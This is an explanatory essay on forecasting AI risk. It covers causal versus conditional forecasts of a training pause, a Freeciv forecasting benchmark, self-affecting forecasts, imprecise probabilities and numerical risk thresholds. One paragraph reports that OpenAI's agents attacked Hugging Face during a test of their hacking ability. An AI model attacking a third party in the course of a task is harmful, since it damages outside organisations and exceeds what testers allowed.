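But a forecaster can often predict what a discovery will achieve without knowing what it is. Someone who extended a benchmark trend in early 2024 didn't need to know how reasoning models would work. Popper allowed some social predictions, such as an economist's claim that certain developments will follow under certain conditions. His argument is stronger against forecasts of catastrophe. Keeping control of very capable AI may depend on somebody finding a reliable way to do it, and no trend line measures how close anyone is to that.

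### What follows a pause and what a pause causes

A conditional forecast, *P*(*Y* | *X*), gives the probability of an outcome *Y* if *X* is observed. A causal forecast, *P*(*Y* | do(*X*)), gives the probability of *Y* if somebody deliberately makes *X* happen. People who want a causal forecast often ask for a conditional one by mistake.

In an example from FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts*, a writer at the company asked the AI model Claude Opus 5 for the chance that an event caused mainly by AI would do more than $1 billion of damage. The model estimated about 62% if the United States passed a law pausing frontier training before the end of 2026, and about 8% if it didn't. A hurried policymaker might misread these figures as showing that a pause would make such a disaster nearly eight times as likely.

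Opus 5's explanation was quite different. It gave the law only a 1.5% chance of passing because Congress and the president opposed such measures, and it reasoned that only a severe shock could change their minds so quickly. That shock would probably also involve a lot of damage, making it a confounder, which is something that affects both the supposed cause and the outcome.

A pause can be linked to faster AI progress for the same reason. Imagine 1,000 possible versions of next year. In 200 of them, AI capabilities make an alarming jump early in the year, and half of those lead to a pause.

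| What happens | Versions of the year | Versions in which AI reaches a given threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Jump, then a pause | 100 | 60 |
| Jump, no pause | 100 | 80 |
| No jump, but a pause | 40 | 4 |
| No jump, no pause | 760 | 152 |

AI reaches the threshold in 64 of the 140 versions with a pause, or 46%, and in 232 of the 860 without one, or 27%. Yet a pause lowers the chance from 80% to 60% after a jump, and from 20% to 10% otherwise. To find the effect of deliberately imposing a pause, the forecaster has to weight these figures by how common jumps are, whether or not they lead to a pause:

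$$P(Y \mid \text{do}(X)) = \sum_z P(Y \mid X, z)\,P(z)$$

Here *z* is whether there was a jump. The chance of reaching the threshold is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 10% = 20% with an imposed pause, and 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 20% = 32% without one. The conditional forecasts were accurate, but anyone who used them to judge the policy would have wrongly concluded that a pause raises the chance of reaching the threshold.

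In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking ability. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and on 3 September it launched GPT-6 Astra, which set records on several benchmarks. It is more likely that OpenAI paused because its models were already so capable than that the pause improved them, but a crude dataset would show only a pause followed by a leap in performance.

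The formula works only if the forecaster has identified the important confounders. Astral Codex Ten describes a proposal to have AI forecasters consider many confounders at once. Ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, which is too many to ask a person to consider, but an AI system needs only some extra computing to do it. At least one company already tries something similar, though no studies show how well it works. More factors don't always help. If the forecaster also held fixed how much training companies did after the pause began, her estimate would leave out the main way a pause has any effect.

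FutureSearch tells its AI forecaster to imagine advising the person who is about to decide. It thinks this produces causal forecasts when one person is deciding and supplies the relevant background, and the decision is soon and hard to reverse. One person's decision about whether to award a grant fits these conditions well, but a national pause fits badly because hundreds of legislators would have to agree and could later change their minds. FutureSearch says the instruction didn't fix the pause example. FutureSearch sells these forecasts, and its evidence is mainly that the AI's reasoning looks like a good human adviser's.

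### Testing causal forecasts in a game

Causal forecasts are difficult to score because we can observe only one course of events. If a government imposes an AI pause, nobody sees what would have happened without it. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) avoids this problem by using Freeciv, a free strategy game in which computer-controlled civilisations build cities, develop technologies and fight one another.

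The researchers save a game at turn 60 and give the forecaster a written report on it. The forecaster then predicts, for example, how many cities a civilisation will have at turn 240. For a causal question, the researchers copy the saved game, change one thing and let the copy run. They have tried switching a civilisation's government to a republic and adding 500 gold to its treasury.

For each change, nine AI models forecast the outcome twice, once without being told about the change and once after being told. Being told moved every model's forecasts slightly closer, on average, to what happened in the altered game, by 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold.

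To test whether Claude Opus 4.5 was responding to the change itself or just to the word "if", the researchers gave it a condition that changed nothing. Its Brier score stayed about the same, at 0.165 compared with 0.169. When they told it about the republic, its score worsened to 0.360, well above the 0.25 it would have scored by always answering 50%. The model clearly responded to the content of the condition, but that didn't make its forecasts good.

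The game also lets researchers collect many examples of rare disasters. At the longest forecast ranges, a model gave each civilisation's treasury only a 10% chance of ending up below a certain level, but about half did. Models that underestimate collapse this badly in a game might do the same in the real world, where it could take decades to find out.

Lee and colleagues describe the causal tests as demonstrations, and they haven't yet released the matching set of ordinary conditional questions. Freeciv's rules never change and its computer players follow fixed programs, so the game is stable in a way that AI policy is not. Astral Codex Ten suggests that the gap between ordinary and causal forecasting might still be similar in the game and in reality. That seems worth testing, but a good score in Freeciv would mainly show that a forecaster can tell causes from correlations when the rules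 don't change.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

Forecasts can also affect the events they predict. Gordon Moore predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling at regular intervals, and chip companies adopted his prediction as a target. Sarma and colleagues quote his later remark that it had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Forecasts of rapid AI progress could work the same way by attracting money and researchers. They could also lead governments to slow AI down, which would make the forecasts wrong.

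Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, show that sometimes no correct forecast exists. Suppose that a serious AI accident has a 60% chance this year without a pause and 10% with one, and that a ministry will impose a pause if the published forecast is 30% or more. Any forecast of 30% or more is wrong because the ministry then imposes the pause and the true chance falls to 10%, and any lower forecast is wrong because the ministry does nothing and the true chance is 60%.

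A less abrupt response can solve this. If the chance of a pause equals the published forecast *f*, the chance of an accident is 0.6 − 0.5*f*, so a forecast of 40% is exactly right. But that forecast no longer gets the best expected Brier score. The forecaster's expected penalty is 0.240 if she publishes 40% and 0.239 if she publishes 42.5%, because exaggerating the risk makes an accident less likely and therefore easier to predict. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules fail in general when forecasts affect outcomes.

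They recommend forecasting the outcome separately for each possible response. A forecast of a 60% chance of an accident without a pause and 10% with one remains correct whatever the ministry does, as long as the forecast affects accidents only through the ministry's decision and no confounder affects both the decision and accidents. If companies read the forecast and improve their security, the two numbers will be wrong again.

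Paying people for such forecasts can also reward false ones if the ministry simply picks the policy with the lower forecast. Suppose the current forecasts are 10% with a pause and 40% without, and an expert knows the second figure should be 20%. If he says so, the ministry still imposes the pause, so nobody can score his correction and he earns nothing. If he claims 9%, the ministry doesn't pause, although that is the more dangerous policy, and he is paid because 9% is closer to the truth than 40%.

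*Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) describes a remedy, which is to make the decision partly random. The ministry might choose the policy with the better forecast 95% of the time and the other policy 5% of the time, and scale up the payments for the rarer choice to match. This gives forecasters a financial reason to be honest, but the ministry must sometimes choose the policy it believes is more likely to cause a disaster. It is hard to imagine a government agreeing to that for AI.

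Many forecasters avoid the problem by assuming that nobody will slow AI down. The AI Impacts survey tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, and a forecaster can give a date for progress "as fast as technically feasible". This separates a prediction about technology from one about politics, but it also gives the forecaster an excuse if the prediction is wrong. In September 2026 OpenAI announced another pause, this time with no fixed end date, so if AI doesn't reach a threshold forecast for 2027, the forecaster can say that the assumption failed.

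She can limit the excuse by saying in advance how much difference a pause would make. For example, she might forecast a median date of June 2027 if the leading companies train without interruption, with each month of a general pause adding between two weeks and two months. She then couldn't blame a two-week pause at one company if AI reached the threshold two years late.

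## Stating and using imprecise estimates

A forecaster can show how uncertain she is by giving a range, such as an estimate that each month of a pause would delay AI by between two weeks and two months. People who forecast catastrophe more often give a single number, which readers interpret very differently. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said her views were techno-optimistic because she put the probability of an AI apocalypse at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor, who cite her remark in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, would call someone a techno-optimist only if their estimate were about a thousand times lower.

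### A die with three hidden faces

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that a single probability hides how much of the uncertainty about AI catastrophe is ignorance rather than randomness. He imagines a six-sided die of which a player has seen only three faces. One has a star and two are blank. The player can answer three different questions about the next roll:

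| Question | Lohn's term | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| How strong is the evidence for a star? | Belief | 1/6 | She has seen one star, and there are six faces |
| How likely is a star? | Probability | 1/3 | One of the three faces she has seen has a star |
| How much room does the evidence leave for a star? | Plausibility | 4/6 | Only two faces are definitely blank |

Lohn records this as a triplet, [*C*, *N*, *I*], of certainty for, certainty against and ignorance, which add up to one. For the die it is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is *C* and plausibility is *C* + *I*. He calculates probability as *C*/(*C* + *N*), which leaves out ignorance.

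An expert who gives a 25% chance of catastrophe could therefore mean [0.25, 0.75, 0] or [0.001, 0.003, 0.996]. In the first case, she thinks she knows everything relevant, and her belief, probability and plausibility are all 25%. In the second, she has almost no evidence either way, so her belief is 0.1% and her plausibility is 99.7%. A minister might respond to the first estimate with safeguards and to the second with research.

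Lohn also shows that people with very different probabilities could agree about the evidence for a catastrophe. He takes 0.1% and 25% as the estimates of the sceptical and concerned groups in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The triplet [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] gives the first probability and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] gives the second, both with a belief of 0.05%. The groups would then disagree only about the evidence against a catastrophe and how much they don't know. This is only a mathematical possibility, because nobody asked the groups whether they agree in this way.

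The conversion to probability, *C*/(*C* + *N*), is questionable because it treats the hidden faces as if they resembled the visible ones. A player who gives each hidden face an even chance of having a star gets 5/12, or 42%, instead of 1/3. Assuming an even chance for the unknown part also turns [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] into 50% instead of 25%. An analyst can't convert a triplet to a probability, or a probability to a triplet, without assuming something about the unknown part.

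Plausibility is also close to 100% for anything that people know little about, which makes it a poor guide to which risks deserve money. Lohn's practical advice doesn't depend on the mathematics, though. He wants policymakers to keep asking for a probability, and also to ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and, separately, that it won't. Those questions take almost no effort to ask, and the answers would help a reader interpret the probability.

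### Combining experts who disagree

Suppose one expert is 15% confident in a catastrophe and another is 20% confident. Lohn combines them with Dempster's rule, which multiplies each part of one triplet by each part of the other. If the experts claim complete knowledge, their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. They agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 and on no catastrophe with 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. The remaining 0.29 is conflict, where one expert supports catastrophe and the other rules it out.

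Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up the rest, so belief in catastrophe is 0.03/0.71, or 4.2%. Yager's rule instead counts the conflict as ignorance. For experts who have read the same articles, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which is closer to an average.

| What the experts' other 85% and 80% mean | Method | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty that no catastrophe will happen | Dempster's rule | 4.2% | 4.2% |
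| Certainty that no catastrophe will happen | Yager's rule | 3% | 32% |
| Ignorance | Either rule | 32% | 100% |
| A mixture, because the analyst considers each expert 30% reliable | Dempster's rule | 7.8% | 58% |
| The same mixture, from experts who read the same articles | Logarithmic pooling | 5.2% | 75% |

The same two opinions can produce a belief of 3% or 32%. The 4.2% is lower than either expert's figure because the calculation starts from 50% and so counts both estimates as evidence against a catastrophe. If both experts had started from a base rate of 1%, and independent evidence had raised their estimates to 15% and 20%, Bayes' theorem would give a combined probability of 81%.

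Dempster's rule can also give absurd results when experts disagree strongly. In an example from Lotfi Zadeh, a critic whom Lohn cites, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and another is 99% sure of concussion. Each gives the remaining 1% to a brain tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis they share, so the rule assigns it 100%. Yager's rule assigns 99.99% to ignorance, which is more sensible but offers little help with the diagnosis.

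Lohn accepts that no rule suits every case. He also concedes that experts who state a belief are still trying to quantify the unknowable, and that they have less practice stating beliefs than probabilities. He recommends the method mainly for communicating uncertainty, and there is no evidence yet that it makes forecasts more accurate.

### Ranges of probability

Philosophers and statisticians have an older method, which uses a set of probabilities instead of a single one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee in which each member has an exact probability that fits the evidence. The committee as a whole represents one person's opinion. For example, someone might say that the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 is between 0.01% and 1%, without favouring any number in that range.

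The economist Daniel Ellsberg devised a well-known example of why people might want imprecise estimates. An urn holds 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities fits both choices, because the first implies that red is more likely than blue, and the second implies the opposite. Someone who gives blue a probability range from 0 to 2/3 can explain both choices as a preference for known odds.

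Making decisions with a range of probabilities requires a new rule. Suppose that a safeguard costs 1 and would prevent a loss of 1,000, and that the committee members' probabilities of that loss range from 0.01% to 1%. The ministry spends 1 if it buys the safeguard and faces an expected loss of between 0.1 and 10 if it doesn't. Under a cautious rule, the ministry compares the worst expected results and buys the safeguard, because losing 1 is better than losing 10. A more permissive rule, from the philosopher Isaac Levi, allows any option that at least one committee member considers best, so the ministry may buy the safeguard or not.

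The cautious rule depends only on the top of the range. If one alarmed member said 10% and everyone else said 0.01%, the rule would still justify spending up to 100. The permissive rule avoids this but gives the ministry no advice.

### Indecision and ranges that never narrow

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argued that this freedom leads people into foolish choices. Suppose someone knows nothing about a coin's bias, and a stranger offers her two bets, one after the other. Bet A loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails, and bet B wins $15 on heads and loses $10 on tails. Her expected result from either bet alone is anywhere between −$10 and $15, so Levi's rule lets her refuse both, even though accepting both would have guaranteed her $5.

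Elga at first claimed that no decision rule for imprecise probabilities could forbid refusing both bets, but he acknowledged in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012) that other philosophers had found one that does. Bradley and Steele reply in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (2014) that his assumptions are too strong and that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable series of choices. A government can avoid the mistake of refusing both bets by judging related decisions together, such as whether to fund one programme that would be useful if AI advances quickly and another that would be useful if it doesn't.

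A more serious difficulty for AI forecasts is that wide ranges may not narrow with evidence. Suppose that someone makes an observation that is ten times as likely if a hypothesis is true as if it is false, and later makes another independent one:

| Starting range | After one observation | After two |
|---|---|---|
| 0% to 100% | 0% to 100% | 0% to 100% |
| 1% to 99% | 9.2% to 99.9% | 50.3% to 99.99% |

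Every committee member in the top row learns from the evidence, but the range includes members who started arbitrarily close to 0%, and a tenfold increase in the odds barely changes their probabilities. The statistician Peter Walley replied that a range of 0% to 100% is a trivial state of opinion, and that people who rule out even a small part of that range at the start can learn. Vallinder argues in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* that the problem is more general.

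Walley's reply means that forecasters must justify the ends of their ranges, just as they would a single number. A sensible starting range helps only if strong evidence arrives, and neither group in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* expected much such evidence by 2030.

Evidence can widen a range. Suppose a friend who knows whether some claim is true writes the correct answer, yes or no, on the heads side of a fair coin and the wrong answer on the tails side. She paints over the heads and tails markings and tosses the coin, which lands with "yes" showing. Before the toss, the chance of heads was exactly 50%. Now the coin has landed heads if the claim is true and tails if it is false, so someone with a range of 0% to 100% for the claim must have the same range for heads. The range for heads would have widened just as much if the coin had shown "no". Eva and Stern, in *Comparative Opinion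 Loss*, show that similar effects arise in many other theories of rational belief, so the problem isn't unique to imprecise probability.

### What a choice reveals

Bayesians, who represent opinions with exact probabilities, reply that decisions imply a probability anyway. If the ministry cares only about expected cost, buying the safeguard implies a probability of at least 0.1%, and refusing it implies a probability of at most 0.1%.

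But a purchase shows only which side of 0.1% the ministry's estimate is on. Observers would need to see many choices at different prices to work out an exact probability, and a ministry with no settled opinion might choose inconsistently. The ministry might also refuse only because it lacks the money or the legal power to buy.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that being undecided is different from being indifferent. If the ministry thought the probability was exactly 0.1%, a tiny discount on the safeguard would be enough to make it buy, but if its range runs from 0.01% to 1%, it would still be undecided after the discount. So the Bayesian reply shows that a decision-maker has to compare the risk with some break-even point, but a very rough estimate is often enough for that.

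### When a better estimate would change the decision

If a safeguard costs *c*, prevents a loss *L*, and works with probability *e*, it is worth buying on expected cost when the probability of the loss is above:

$$p^* = \frac{c}{e \times L}$$

A safeguard that costs 1 and always prevents a loss of 1,000 is therefore worth buying at any probability above 0.1%. Two experts who say 1% and 10% can stop arguing, because both should buy it. If they say 0.01% and 1%, the decision depends entirely on who is right. The table shows how this changes with the cost:

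| Cost of preventing a loss of 1,000 | Break-even probability | At 0.01% | At 1% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.005% | Buy | Buy | Buy |
| 1 | 0.1% | Don't buy | Buy | Buy |
| 50 | 5% | Don't buy | Don't buy | Buy |
| 200 | 20% | Don't buy | Don't buy | Don't buy |

The same test applies to estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, which superforecasters put at 0.38% and AI experts at 3%. If the loss is 1,000 and the safeguard always works, both groups should buy it if it costs less than 3.8 and refuse it if it costs more than 30. Their disagreement affects the decision only if the cost is between 3.8 and 30.

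The calculation also depends on *e*, the probability that the safeguard works. If the safeguard costs 1 but works only one time in 20, the break-even probability of catastrophe rises from 0.1% to 2%, so the safeguard is worth its cost at a probability of 10% but not at 1%. Estimating *e* requires a causal forecast, which is usually harder to get than a forecast of the loss itself.

People also disagree about the size of the loss. Someone who counts every possible future life can make *L* so large that even a one-in-a-billion risk justifies almost any sacrifice. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal happiness outweighs what they give up by believing. Even if only people alive today count, a 1% chance of extinction means about 80 million expected deaths, and a 0.01% chance means 800,000. Narayanan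 and Kapoor fear that a government that took the 1% seriously would feel obliged to consider drastic measures, such as stopping AI development, on the basis of a guess.

### Forecasts as planning scenarios

Sarma and colleagues, in their review for RAND, advise governments to treat forecasts as scenarios to plan for. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without agreeing on how likely it is. Officials could likewise plan for AGI arriving in 2030, in 2050, or through a quite different technology, and begin with measures that help in every case. The review's examples include hiring technical experts and building the capacity to test AI systems.

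Different policies would depend on different evidence. Security measures should begin once a model demonstrates dangerous abilities, even if the company hasn't released it. Help for workers can follow measured job losses, though governments need years to set it up. Research funding should continue regardless of the forecasts. The review also recommends concrete triggers for rethinking a plan, such as AI completing multiweek software projects on its own or automating more than half of AI research.

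This approach still involves probabilities. Planners have to decide which scenarios are plausible, and a department that can prepare for only three out of ten is ranking them even if it doesn't write down percentages. Sarma and colleagues also warn that people can justify almost any precaution by pointing to a possible catastrophe. The harm from premature rules is harder to see, since nobody can count the inventions people never pursued. If AGI arrives within one to four years, as some company leaders expect, many of the recommended preparations won't be ready.

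The triggers have problems too. METR's tasks in May 2026 were too short to show whether AI could complete multiweek projects, so officials would have needed another test. Sarma and colleagues caution against "trip wires" that automatically set off a response, because nobody can specify the right response far in advance. They observe that AI has already passed professional exams and saturated difficult benchmarks without any one milestone dramatically changing policy. But if a trigger commits nobody to anything, officials can ignore it when it is inconvenient. Officials could instead commit in advance to a public review within, say, 60 days of a trigger being met, and leave the response open.

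### Policies that suit a range of estimates

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to adopt policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk of extinction is negligible. Better computer security at AI companies might qualify, because it also protects against ordinary theft. Restrictions on AI development would not qualify, and Narayanan and Kapoor think such restrictions would probably increase that risk.

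This rule is easy to defend to the public, but it can exclude good insurance. Suppose a safeguard costs 1, prevents a loss of 1,000 and has no other benefits. If the loss has a 1% probability, the safeguard is worth ten times its price. It still fails the test, as most fire extinguishers would, because it would waste money if the risk were negligible.

A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected that policies should also have to be helpful if the risk is high. The reader added that if nobody can estimate the risk reliably, they can't be confident that restrictions would increase it. In a footnote, Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on people who want to limit others' freedom. That principle is reasonable for a ban on releasing models openly, but it is a weaker argument against cheap measures that restrict hardly anyone.

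### Numerical limits on risk

Some industries set explicit limits on the chance of a catastrophe. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires catastrophic failures of an aircraft to happen less than once in a billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous flying. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) proposes that AI developers eventually set similar limits, such as a 10% annual chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. That is far looser than the aviation rule. A constant 10% annual chance adds up to a 65% chance within ten years.

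A limit could also apply to the increase in risk. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give the example of a rule that AI must not raise the chance of a given amount of cybercrime damage by more than a set number of percentage points. The Forecasting Research Institute's biosecurity experts thought that one AI ability would raise the yearly risk of a major human-caused epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5%, or to only 0.4% with strong safeguards. Under a limit of one percentage point, a company could release a model with that ability only if it had the safeguards. The rule would be clear, but all three risk estimates are judgements.

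Current practice is much vaguer. Companies mostly define dangerous abilities with phrases such as "meaningful uplift", which *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) considers too imprecise to enforce consistently. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one framework 0% on whether it stated its risk tolerance in numbers, although the framework described severe harm as thousands of deaths or injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), no major jurisdiction has publicly decided what failure rate is acceptable for high-risk AI.

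Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to derive industry-wide limits. They found too little evidence to set one for biological weapons. For cyberattacks, they estimated that offering a highly capable model to the public could add $67.9 billion a year in expected harm. They compared this with the $1 billion in damage that a California law treats as catastrophic, though the law refers to a single incident rather than a yearly total.

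The $67.9 billion estimate depends on a baseline for worldwide cybercrime that could be five times too high, and on guesses about how much AI helps attackers. It also leaves out how much AI helps defenders. Even with the lowest baseline, the estimate would be about $14 billion, still far above the reference point. For access limited to vetted customers, the result depends on the assumptions, and a better estimate could change the decision. About 73% of the estimated harm comes from common attacks such as phishing, so many small frauds could exceed a limit on total expected damage without any risk of a catastrophe.

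A regulator can't tell from experience whether a company is keeping within a strict limit. To establish with 95% confidence that the yearly risk of a catastrophe is below 1%, the regulator would need about 300 years without one, under unchanged conditions. The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) points out that companies would also have a reason to choose low estimates. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that AI developers already use the language of safety engineering to make unverifiable claims look respectable.

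According to the OECD.AI article *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, participants at the AI Action Summit also raised the lack of incident data, but others replied that nuclear power was new too when people began discussing limits for it. Nuclear engineers, however, could test components such as pumps and valves. For now, Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use risk estimates to help decide where to set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on those thresholds when deciding whether to release a model. Testers can check whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, but a mistaken risk estimate could still put the threshold in the wrong place.
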